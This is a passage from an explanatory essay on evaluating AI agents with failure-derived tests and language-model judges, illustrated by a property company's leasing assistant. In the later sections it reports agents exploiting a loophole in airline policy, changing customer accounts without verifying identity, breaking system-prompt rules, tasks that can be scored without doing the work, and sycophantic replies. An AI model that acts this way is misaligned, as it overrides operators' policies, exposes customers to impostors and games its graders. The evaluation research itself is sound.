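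These percentages describe code that already contained a fault, so they don't mean that up to 17% of all model-written tests are harmful. The faults were artificial, and the study used only one model. The method also favoured tests that enforced faults because, like most such tools, it prompted the model to keep revising each test until it passed on the existing code, which discourages tests that expose mistakes. Charoosaei and colleagues counted the tests that still failed when the attempts ran out, but an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

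The same mechanism can affect agents, although the percentages can't be applied to them. Suppose the property company wants a regression suite quickly, so it saves 200 recent conversations and has a model write checks that the assistant's current behaviour passes. If the assistant has been quoting last year's pet deposit, some of the checks will require that amount. When someone corrects the figure, the suite will report the correction as a regression.

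Tests built from confirmed failures are less likely to accept wrong behaviour as correct, because a person has already judged the recorded behaviour wrong and the test has to fail on it. The risk is greater if the team takes the expected answer from the repaired agent's next reply without asking the expert. For example, the repaired assistant may cancel the Friday tour correctly but give the wrong address for Saturday. The expected result should come from the leasing manager or the company's records, although even then the test may check something the renter didn't want.

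### What would settle the question

None of these experiments measured how many real agent failures can become repeatable tests. Chronicle's incidents used a simulated model, and Kohl and colleagues didn't count successes and failures. ProbeAgent came closest. Most of its explanations described errors that rarely or never recurred, but it gave the agent new tasks with a similar trigger instead of the original ones.

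A better study would collect a few hundred logged failures from several companies, with enough data to recreate the conditions of each. Researchers would run the unrepaired agent on every failure at least 29 times with the whole run live, and at least 29 times with the steps before the failure replayed from the log. This would show how many failures recur, how often, and how much of the variation comes from the model. For each failure, they would then try a repair that an expert had verified and, separately, a harmless rewording of the prompt, to see whether the test could distinguish the two. Repeating the study six months later would show how many tests had become outdated.

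If most failures recurred in at least a quarter of trials, a dozen runs per task would usually be enough, and Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 real failures would look easy to follow. If most recurred in fewer than one trial in 100, teams would do better to repair the tools where they can, test those repairs by replay, and rely on live monitoring for the rest.

The property company could run the first part on its own. The leasing manager found 44 failures, and running 29 trials of each would take 1,276 runs, or about $38 at three cents a run. For an agent that costs $5 a run, the same trials would cost more than $6,000. A team with such an agent could start with five trials per failure, which would be enough to find the failures that happen at least half the time.

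## Whether a language-model judge reproduces the expert's verdict

The property company's prompt change didn't stop the handover failures, so the company builds a language-model judge to detect them. It can then run the judge on conversations the leasing manager has already labelled and see how often the two disagree. Most published comparisons of this kind report high agreement, but a judge can have high overall agreement and still miss most failures or reject a lot of good work.

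### Building the judge

The judge's prompt might look like this:

```
question:   Did the assistant bring in staff when the renter needed them?
PASS:       it sent the request to staff, or the renter no longer
            needed help (for example, accepted a plain "no")
FAIL:       the renter still needed help that the assistant couldn't
            give, and no request reached staff
UNKNOWN:    the trace lacks the tool calls or breaks off early
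examples:   trace 58   asked if ferrets are OK; "I'll check on that";
                       no request to staff                       FAIL
            trace 83   asked about a gym; learned there isn't one;
                       said thanks and left                      PASS
output:     a short explanation, then PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN
```

Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a task and warns that vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts. The definitions therefore have to cover borderline cases, such as the renter who is happy with a plain "no". Borderline conversations make better examples than obvious ones, because they show the model how the manager separates a pass from a fail.

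Anthropic suggests the "unknown" option so that a judge without enough information doesn't make something up. The manager can read the conversations marked "unknown" herself, but the company should report how many there are, because a judge that answers only the easy cases will look more accurate than it is. Unclear cases can inflate published results too. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84 to 0.92 between a judge and a person, but it treated every case the person found ambiguous as agreement, and the two samples contained only 42 and 31 items.

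The expert shouldn't see the judge's verdicts while labelling, since a confident explanation could sway her. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with tools and images, followed this rule when three experts labelled 100 runs. It also gave them exactly the information the judge had, so any disagreement came from reading the same evidence differently. This tests the judge's reasoning fairly, but the leasing manager should also look at the real calendar, in case the trace omits something that she and the judge both need.

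### Splitting the labelled traces

The manager labels 200 conversations, including 84 handover failures that she found mostly by searching for likely cases. The team divides them into three sets:

| Set | Failures | Good conversations | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples | 4 | 6 | Show the judge where the line is |
| Tuning set | 40 | 50 | Find disagreements and rewrite the prompt |
| Final check | 40 | 60 | Measure the finished judge once |

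The prompt contains the answers to the ten examples, so getting those right doesn't show that the judge can reproduce the expert's verdict on new conversations. The score on the tuning set is more reliable at first, but each time the team reads the disagreements and rewrites the definitions, the wording fits those 90 conversations a little better than it fits new ones.

The best prompt's score on the tuning set is also partly luck. If the team tries ten prompts that would each catch 80% of handover failures in the long run, the best of them will probably catch close to 90% of the 40 in the tuning set. This estimate assumes that the prompts make independent errors. In practice their errors overlap, so the effect is smaller. The final check avoids both problems if the team stops editing the prompt before the check runs. If the team edits the prompt again after a disappointing result, it will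 need fresh labels for the next final check.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

If 10% of traces fail, a judge that passes every trace agrees with the expert 90% of the time but never finds a failure. That judge's kappa is zero, which is one reason researchers prefer kappa to raw agreement.

The difference can be large in practice. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a rule-based score agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 agent traces about whether the evidence supported the answer. The judge approved 6.4% of the answers and the rules approved 20.9%. Two graders approving answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, so kappa was only 0.09. (Neither grader was an expert, so the comparison doesn't reveal which was right.)

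A judge can have a good kappa even when the test has too few cases to estimate its error rates precisely. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compares a judge with human labels on 50 answers and finds agreement on 48, for a kappa of 0.83. The judge failed 42 of the 43 answers that people had marked wrong, but it also failed one of the seven they had marked right. That is 14% of the right answers, but with only seven cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The judge also had the correct answers to compare against, which a judge of live conversations usually lacks.

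Coverage (*C*) and the false failure rate (*F*), the two measures SPADE used to choose its checks, keep missed failures separate from wrongly failed good outputs. In the leasing company's final check, the counts are:

| | Manager: good | Manager: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 54 | 6 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 34 |

*C* is therefore 34/40, or 85%, and *F* is 6/60, or 10%.

Practitioners often report a true positive rate and a true negative rate instead, which depend on whether a pass or a failure counts as "positive". If a pass is positive, the true positive rate is 1 − *F* (90% here) and the true negative rate is *C* (85%). If a failure is positive, as it usually is in work on detecting errors, the two figures swap. Comparing two judges therefore requires knowing which convention each report uses.

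### Correcting the judge's pass rate

With *C* and *F*, a team can work back from the pass rate the judge reports to the one the expert would have reported. Let *p* be the true pass rate. The judge passes a share 1 − *F* of the good traces and a share 1 − *C* of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports, *q*, is:

```
q  =  p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − C)
   =  (1 − C) + p(C − F)

so    p  =  (q − 1 + C) / (C − F)
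```

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

If the leasing assistant handles handovers properly in 92% of the month's 2,000 conversations, there are 160 failures. The judge flags 136 of them, along with 184 of the 1,840 good conversations. The measured pass rate is therefore 84%, which implies twice as many failures as there are, and more than half of the flagged conversations are good. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.84 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.92.

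A judge with these error rates understates pass rates above 60% and overstates those below. It also multiplies any change in the pass rate by *C* − *F*, so an eight-point improvement in the assistant would appear as six points.

The correction applies only to totals. It can't identify which 184 conversations the judge wrongly failed, so someone still has to read a failed conversation before changing the agent because of it.

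### How uncertain the correction is

*C* and *F* are estimates from small samples. With 34 of 40 failures caught, the true coverage could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. Six mistakes in 60 are compatible with a false failure rate of 5% to 20%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that combines these uncertainties with the sampling error in *q*. For the leasing company, the interval for the assistant's success rate runs from about 84% to 100% even after the judge has graded 2,000 conversations, so the company can't tell whether the assistant fails one renter in six or almost none.

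Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from *F*, because most live conversations are good. If the manager labelled another 300 good conversations, the interval would shrink to about five points on either side. Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels would assign roughly 80 of every 100 here to good conversations. Husain and Shankar emphasize collecting failures more, which makes sense if the team mainly wants to know whether the judge detects them.

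A manager who has time to label hundreds of conversations could estimate the pass rate without a judge. A random sample of 400 would give it to within about three percentage points. Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge combined with expert labels gives a more precise estimate than the same number of expert labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs needs an accuracy of at least 85% when half of the outputs are good, which is the best case, and about 94% when 92% are good. None of the seven judges they assessed using Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

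The stronger statistical argument for a judge is that the labels can be reused. If the assistant improves next month, the formula still works as long as *C* and *F* stay the same. Without a judge, the manager would have to read a new random sample.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that takes the judge's pass rate and adds the average gap between the expert's verdicts and the judge's on a labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which methods of this type are more precise than the formula. However, the basic version needs a labelled sample with about the same pass rate as live traffic. In the leasing company's final check, the manager and the judge each passed 60 of the 100 conversations, so the average gap is zero and the method would leave the 84% uncorrected. The formula works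 with a sample that deliberately contains extra failures, so it is the better choice for most teams that build tests from failures.

If the labelled failures are easier to recognise than the rest, neither method can correct for it. The manager found many of her labelled failures by searching for "I'll check on that". If the judge misses more of the handover failures that are worded differently, its real coverage is below 85%.

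Comparisons between two versions of an agent can also mislead, because the judge may be more accurate on one version than on the other. Suppose the company moves the assistant to a model that writes longer replies. The true pass rate stays at 92%, but the judge now wrongly fails 20% of good conversations instead of 10%, so its reported pass rate falls from 84% to about 75%. If the company corrects that figure with the old *C* and *F*, it gets 80%, and the new version appears 12 points worse than the old one.

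Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single estimate of *C* and *F* put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well away from zero. The judge's *C* − *F* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a shared correction. To do this, the property company would need to label some conversations from the new version too.

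### An early test: EvalGen

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that shows developers coverage and false failures while they choose graders. GPT-4 suggests criteria and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate graders for each criterion, either as code or as prompts for a judge. While the candidates run, the developer marks outputs good or bad. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that are likely bad and likely good, based on the graders' results, because a small random sample gave erratic results. For each criterion, it keeps the candidate that best matches the developer's marks.

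The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that derives its criteria without asking the developer. They used outputs from GPT-3.5 on two tasks, extracting information from doctor-patient conversations without including personal details and writing product descriptions from details and reviews on Amazon. Two of the researchers graded every output. EvalGen received 16 of those grades per task, while SPADE received all of them.

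| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Product: EvalGen | Product: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (bad ones) | 84 (27) | 84 (27) | 100 (49) | 100 (49) |
| Graders kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

EvalGen did at least as well with fewer graders and far fewer grades, which suggests that asking people about the criteria was worthwhile. But neither tool produced graders that a company should rely on. EvalGen's medical graders missed two-thirds of the bad outputs, so the formula gives a reported pass rate of 0.67 + 0.68 × 0.23, or about 83%, when 68% of the outputs were good. The product graders would have given a pass rate of 44% when 51% of the outputs were good.

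The correction wouldn't have helped much with the medical task, where *C* − *F* was only 0.23. An error of three points in the reported pass rate would have moved the corrected figure by 13 points. These results are also weak evidence about current judges, because they date from 2024 and two of the three medical graders were code-based checks.

The main text of the EvalGen paper describes the alignment score as the harmonic mean of coverage and the false failure rate, which would reward graders for rejecting good outputs. The published scores match the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. For the medical task, coverage is 0.33 and the false failure rate is 0.10, so the score is 2 × 0.33 × 0.90 / (0.33 + 0.90), or 0.483.

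### Which failures judges catch

More recent studies compare judges with people on agent traces, and how well they agree depends on the question. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 traces on six dimensions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which studies agents doing favours for one another, compared its judge with labels two of its authors agreed on for 50 tasks.

| Source | What the judge had to decide | Kappa |
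|---|---|---|
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | Whether the agent did, approved, refused or ignored the favour | 0.97 |
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | Whether the other agent had asked it directly | 0.92 |
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | Whether it did the favour on request or volunteered | 0.83 |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | Whether the agent kept to its plan | 0.82 |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | Whether it worked efficiently | 0.73 |
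| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | Whether its reasoning was consistent | 0.64 |

Judges seem to be better at assessing events that the trace records plainly than at assessing the quality of the reasoning. The last three figures come from the development traces and may be slightly high, because a similar agreement measure, averaged over all the dimensions, fell from 0.73 on those traces to 0.67 on the test traces. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested three judges on 126 runs of agents that operate a screen. Each judge matched the human labels 88% to 92% of the time. Agreement was lowest on tasks that depended on icons, layout and images.

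Kappa still combines the two kinds of error. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, separates them by inserting known faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. The test set contains 100 clean runs and 300 with a single fault. The same small model, with 14 billion parameters, judged them in two ways:

| What was in the run | Failed when reading only the request and reply | Failed when told to check every step |
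|---|---|---|
| One of four faults that leave the reply unchanged, such as a refund without an eligibility check | 34–76%, depending on the fault | 100% |
| The agent stopped before finishing | 100% | 96% |
| The reply contained an invented promise | 50% | 18% |
| No fault | 33% | 0% |

The 34–76% in the first row is misleading. The judge read exactly the same reply as in the matching clean run and marked both as failures equally often, so it had detected nothing. The leasing assistant's double bookings would cause the same problem, since "You're all set for Saturday!" reads the same whether or not the Friday booking is still there. If code can't check for such a failure, a judge needs to see the tool calls to catch it.

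The invented promises are more worrying for the property company. When the judge checked every step, it caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. An offer of a video tour that doesn't exist is the same kind of fault, so a judge given only a general instruction to check the agent's work may miss it. The company should give the judge the list of available tours and ask directly whether the offered tour is on it.

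A smaller model marked 99% of the faulty runs as failures, but it also marked all 100 clean runs as failures. The better judge passed every clean run, though its true false failure rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs contained a fault, nearly half of its alarms would be false. Mohammadi also inserted the faults artificially, and real agents make a different mix of mistakes.

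A deployed system can miss failures even when its judge notices them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used conversations generated by a script to study their company's agent, which takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the automatic release check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In another, it caught none of the 23 defects they found.

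The release check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored the judge's scores. The judge had reported a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those reports concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. Because the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Giving each known failure type its own judge, and letting that judge block a release, would fix this fault. It could also cause many false alarms, since a judge that reports suspected bugs in 57% of conversations may often be wrong.

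The correction formula gives no result for a release check like this one. The check passed everything, so *C* and *F* were both zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

Zhang and colleagues also found that problems involving several turns of a conversation were harder to catch. A judge can spot a reply in the wrong language from that reply alone, but has to compare turns to notice that the customer never confirmed an order. Handover failures often require this comparison too, because the assistant's promise to check looks fine unless the judge also notices that nobody checked before the conversation ended.

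### When the judge shares the agent's blind spots

If the leasing assistant takes "two weeks from Friday" to mean this Friday, a judge running on the same model may accept the wrong date. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked for mistakes that come from the model and persist whatever the prompt. With each of two models, it ran five judging methods over 931 phone-agent runs with human labels, picked out the runs that at least four methods got wrong, and sorted them into seven categories. Errors shared by four out of five methods suggest that rewriting the prompt may not be enough, although some methods will make the same mistake by coincidence.

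Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't seem to help either. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote of three runs caught 84% of the faults, compared with 86% for a single run.

Using a different model for the judge is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is thin. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a GPT judge did, but on only 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini. The choice of model can matter in other ways, too. *iOSWorld* also compared several judges on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Most pairs had agreement scores between 0.74 and 0.90, but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.53 to 0.74 with the others.

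Giving the judge facts that the agent lacked is probably more effective. If its prompt includes a calendar and the correct date, for example, the judge only has to compare two dates. A shared blind spot will also show up as low coverage in the final check, provided that no model with the same blind spot chose the traces.

### When the judge model changes

A judge that passed its final check can become unreliable when the team upgrades the model behind it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the judging prompt fixed and replaced the model with a newer one from the same family. Their judges scored machine-learning research proposals rather than agent traces.

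The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the old one. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a set of reference proposals, but on the larger set the change was too small to be sure of. The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a team that read only the explanations might not have noticed that the scores had become useless for ranking them.

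The defects that the Mistral judge listed still separated flawed proposals from sound ones. It also scored code reviews normally, and rewording the prompt partly restored its scores on the proposals. A judge that answers a narrow question about one failure may therefore stay more reliable after an upgrade than one that gives an overall score, though the study didn't test pass-or-fail judges directly.

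Zhang and Yang propose that a team run a check of about 200 judge calls before switching judges. If only the general level of the scores has moved, the team can adjust for it. If the order has changed, the team has to score everything again with the new judge, and if most items now get the same score, it shouldn't use the new judge. The property company has an easier job because it can run the new model on the 100 final-check conversations and recalculate *C* and *F* without asking the manager for new labels.

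A provider might also change the judge model without the company noticing, and a drop in the pass rate would then look like a problem with the assistant. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the assistant. It tests its method by substituting a smaller judge model and, separately, by telling the original model to score more strictly. A simple precaution is to rerun the judge every week on the same 50 old traces. Because the traces stay the same, a large increase in failures means the judge has changed.

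### A better test of judges

The published comparisons mostly use benchmark tasks and researchers' labels, and they combine missed failures and false failures in one score. A more useful study would take live traces from several companies and measure coverage and false failures separately for each failure type. It would need roughly 200 failures of each type to measure a coverage of about 85% to within five points, and about 400 good traces to measure a false failure rate of 10% to within three points. At the leasing assistant's failure rate, a reviewer would have to read 2,500 randomly chosen conversations to find 200 handover failures, so even a large study could measure only a few failure types this way.

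Two experts from each company should label every trace independently, because if a judge disagrees with the leasing manager 12% of the time, her deputy may disagree with her at least as often. The researchers would then replace the agent's model, and later the judge's, and repeat the measurements with the same prompts.

If the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and still did after both changes, companies could reasonably let them block releases. If accuracy varied as much between failure types as it did in Mohammadi's test, every judge would need its own final check. If *C* and *F* shifted with each new model, the manager would have to keep labelling for as long as the company used the judge. For many failure types, she might then do better to read a random sample herself.

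## Whether passing the suite means users got what they meant

The woman who asked to see the two-bedroom by video wanted to find out, without travelling, whether she would be happy living there. If the leasing assistant replies "Sorry, we don't offer video tours" and books nothing, it passes both graders in the property company's task. The reply is true, but it doesn't help her decide whether to rent the apartment.

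### From a wish to a check

Turning her wish into a test takes several steps, and each can lose part of it:

| | The video-tour request |
|---|---|
| What the renter meant | Decide whether to take the apartment without travelling to see it |
| What she typed | "Could I see the two-bedroom by video this week?" |
| What the manager labelled | Bad: the assistant offered a tour that doesn't exist |
| What the graders check | Bookings match the tours on offer, and the reply tells her there are no video tours |

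The user asked for a video because she could think of no other way to see the apartment, but she didn't give that reason. The manager's label records what was wrong with one reply, which gives little idea of what a good one would contain. The graders then check two facts, so an assistant that apologises, sends the floor plan and suggests that a friend visit gets the same grade as one that only apologises.

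Some of this loss is normal when anyone turns real work into a test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge, and that many jobs have measures of success that no algorithm can score. METR therefore writes benchmark tasks that a newcomer could complete from the instructions alone. A team that builds tasks from its logs starts with requests people made while going about their lives, and usually has only what they typed.

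The video-tour task is still worth keeping because it catches a real failure, but the company can't use it to learn whether renters like her are getting the help they need.

### Criteria that change during grading

Of these steps, labelling has the most direct evidence, because Shankar and colleagues watched nine people use EvalGen and recorded how they reached their verdicts. They also compared the tool's graders with a finished set of labels.

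The researchers recruited participants through a post on Twitter and took the first nine volunteers who had built language-model products. They included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each had up to 40 minutes to build graders while thinking aloud. The graders were for a program that used GPT-3.5 to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Its prompt also included an instruction not to extract hashtags. The participants could see the program's output for 100 tweets. Three of them edited the prompt, and one of these changed the task to judging a tweet's sentiment.

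Two of the nine participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and the other seven started with criteria. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Even so, one participant who graded first discovered rules that weren't in the prompt, and one who started with criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

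Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, who noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", was no longer sure what the ban on hashtags meant and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

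Several people realised they needed to change earlier grades, which the tool allowed. But one person twice marked an output bad just to be consistent with previous grades. Tuning a judge on labels like those would teach it a rule that nobody holds.

At the end, participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The assertions are EvalGen's graders.

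| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The average rating was 3.8, slightly below the midpoint. Shankar and colleagues think the ratings were low mainly because people were still unsure of their own criteria, which a better grading model wouldn't fix.

Some of the higher ratings may also have been too high. Eight of the nine people checked the finished graders mainly by looking at outputs that a grader had failed. Only one read the outputs row by row, which is how someone would notice a bad output that every grader had passed.

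The sample was small: nine developers grading someone else's product, with no customers to think about. A leasing manager with ten years' experience would start with firmer views. But a tweet is far simpler to judge than an agent's trace, and more than half of the developers still changed their minds in under an hour.

### What drift does to a fixed suite

If a team fixes its criteria in advance, its graders can keep applying a standard that the expert has abandoned. Suppose the leasing manager has labelled the 100 conversations in the final check of the handover judge. A month later, after more reading, she decides that besides sending a request to staff, the assistant must tell the renter when to expect a reply. She goes back and changes ten labels from good to bad, all for conversations that the judge had passed.

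| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations that the judge failed | 34 of 40 | 34 of 50 |
| Coverage | 85% | 68% |
| Good conversations that the judge failed | 6 of 60 | 6 of 50 |
| False failure rate | 10% | 12% |

Neither the assistant nor the judge has changed. If the manager hadn't gone back, the company would still believe the judge catches 85% of the failures she cares about.

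Shankar and colleagues doubt that their participants would have settled on fixed criteria given more time. Participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and changing the model or prompt changes the outputs. The researchers compare graders to judges, who have to keep refining a standard as new cases arise, and to teachers, who revise a marking scheme as they see common mistakes. The comparison is reasonable, but a 40-minute session can't show that criteria never settle, since most of the change may come in the first few hundred traces.

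Husain and Shankar accept that criteria change as people label, and they see this as a reason to keep labelling. They argue that people have to observe a system's behaviour before they can state what they want from it, so each new batch of traces may reveal a requirement nobody could have written down earlier. By this reasoning, the manager's rule about reply times is one of the most useful results of her month's reading. They also expect the work to remain necessary as models improve, since even a perfect model could solve the wrong problem. They recommend weekly analysis for a new system until its failure patterns stabilise, and say that monthly may be enough for a mature one unless usage changes. Another round is also needed after an incident or a rise in complaints.

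This is a good reply to the objection that drift makes evals pointless, but changing criteria make scores from different months hard to compare. If the pass rate falls from 92% to 85% after the manager adopts her new rule, the assistant may be no worse than before. To keep scores comparable, the team can save old traces and regrade them whenever the criteria change.

It is harder to know whether new criteria are better. The manager's rule came from thinking about what renters need. The two participants who went from "all" proper nouns to "most" may have realised their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. An expert who reads the same assistant's conversations every week could similarly come to accept its recurring faults.

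A team can check for this by mixing 20 or 30 old conversations into the expert's batch, without marking them, and asking her to explain any verdict she has changed. If her explanation is about renters, the team should probably update the criteria. If it amounts to "the assistant always does that", the old standard was probably better.

### Who speaks for the renter

One expert's labels can leave out the same thing every time, even if her criteria are consistent and well considered. The leasing manager isn't a renter. She drives to work, so she may not notice that the assistant gives only driving directions. She also works for the building, so when a renter asks whether the rent is negotiable, she may approve a reply that quotes the listed price, although the renter wanted to know whether to make an offer.

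People can also agree on the wording of a rule and mean different things by it. Two of EvalGen's participants had a rule against hashtags. One meant that a tweet containing "#Nike" shouldn't produce an entity called Nike. The other wanted the entity, but without the # symbol. The tool gave both the same code-based check, which searched for the # character and so matched only what the second participant wanted. If either had been the product's sole expert, the team would not have heard the other interpretation.

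As a possible remedy, Shankar and colleagues mention having the product's users grade outputs, so that the judges stay in line with what people want. Users know best what they meant, but they are often poor judges of whether an answer is true. A renter can't tell whether the assistant has quoted this year's pet deposit or last year's. Users may also approve of a reply because it flatters them, as some ChatGPT users did with the update that OpenAI withdrew.

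It therefore makes sense to ask the renter whether she got what she came for, and the manager whether the reply was correct and followed the company's rules. The most useful conversations to study are those that satisfy the manager but disappoint the renter, because the manager's own error analysis would have counted them as successes.

### Failures that never enter the log

Users usually have a say through complaints, but complaints are unrepresentative. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and says users rarely explain why something failed.

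Suppose the leasing assistant double-books 10 renters in a month and gives 90 others an answer too vague to use. If half of the double-booked renters complain, but only one in 30 of the others does, the company receives five complaints about double bookings and three about vague answers. Double bookings are 10% of the failures but more than 60% of the complaints. The company may be right to fix them first, since they do more harm. But a suite built from those complaints would contain very few tests for vague answers, and the team might not notice if vague answers became more common.

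Reading a random sample corrects this imbalance only if the reader can see the fault. An assistant might tell a renter that the rent includes parking, which was true until last year. She thanks it and signs the lease. If the manager reads quickly, he or she could easily pass that conversation, and so could a judge whose prompt didn't contain the current terms. The renter discovers the mistake when the first bill arrives and probably complains to the accounts office, where nobody reads the assistant's logs.

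Renters who give up are also hard to spot. When someone stops replying after the assistant's second message, she may have everything she needed, or she may have started writing to another building. For the weekly reading between major reviews, Husain and Shankar would focus on unusually long conversations, sessions with repeated attempts, and traces flagged by automated monitoring. This would probably miss a renter who leaves after one useless reply, because her trace is short and ordinary. For sampling more broadly, they advise sorting traces by a measure such as length and reading the extremes, which would include the shortest ones. The company could then phone a few renters who stopped replying.

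Some people never write to the assistant. If it works only in English, for example, renters who would rather write in Spanish may call another building instead. These people leave no traces, so error analysis can't show how many there are. To find out, the company would have to ask at the leasing office or survey people who looked at the listing.

### When the grader fails the right answer

The losses described so far mostly produce undeserved passes, but a check can also fail an agent that served the user well. The flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed came from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. As Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) explain in *Willful Disobedience*, the benchmark compares the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer with answers that people wrote beforehand. Those answers didn't allow for the loophole that Claude found in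 the airline's policy.

Whether the grade was wrong depends on whose intentions matter. Anthropic considers the customer better off, but an airline might not want an agent that finds ways around its policies. The property company could face the same problem with its 24-hour apartment holds. An assistant that renewed a hold every day would please the renter but could keep the apartment off the market for weeks. If the manager found such a trace among the failures, she would have to decide whether to close the loophole or change the check.

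A check that contradicts the task's own instructions benefits nobody. Some METR tasks, for example, penalised Claude and other models for stopping at the score stated in the instructions. A company that chose a model based on such tasks would favour the one that was worse at following instructions.

METR has since removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy way to score without doing the intended work. Some of these faults may never have changed a grade, but even METR, which specialises in this kind of testing, needed to fix or remove nearly a third of its tasks.

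A team can catch many such contradictions by giving the task's instructions alone to a colleague who hasn't seen the grader, asking them to follow the instructions exactly, and running the grader on the result. The person who writes a reference solution usually knows what the grader checks for, and may satisfy it without noticing that the instructions require something else.

### Broken rules behind a correct result

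An agent can also reach the right result while breaking its instructions. Sharma and colleagues built a tool called AgentPex to find these cases. A language model extracts the explicit rules from the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, and judge models then check the agent's trace against them. For one airline task, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order and combination of steps.

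The researchers selected 450 traces from τ²-bench, covering airline, retail and telecom customer service, with 150 each from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. They removed those with incomplete judge responses and analysed the remaining 424. Of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

That figure overstates the problem for customers, because many of the violations were ones that few customers would object to. Of the 723 violations the researchers counted in Claude's traces, 449 were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, which the prompt prohibited. In one trace, the agent correctly cancelled two conflicting flights, and AgentPex marked it down for remarking that the customer's itinerary now made more sense.

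Other violations were more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. If the customer was genuine, she got what she wanted and the database looked right, but an impostor could have gotten the same changes made. The three models completed between 37.5% and 41.4% of their tasks, so a company comparing them on outcomes alone would not have seen this difference.

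Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. This works for most of these violations, but not for the missing identity checks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers separate the rules an agent must obey from those that are only guidance. The property company could sort the rules in its own prompt this way and write checks only for the mandatory ones.

It would also need to be selective if it used AgentPex. At the reported price of about two cents a trace, running the tool on 2,000 conversations a month would cost roughly $40, but if it flagged 83% of them, the manager would have 1,660 reports to read. The evidence for the tool's accuracy is also limited. People checked 13 reported violations of the rules about replies and agreed with all of them, but with so few cases, up to a fifth of such reports could still be wrong. Checking for broken rules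 also can't replace checking the outcome. At one threshold the researchers tried, low scores on the rules about replies identified only 48% of the traces in which the agent had failed its task.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

None of these studies asked the people who would have to live with an agent's work whether they would accept it. METR did something close to this for software. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.)

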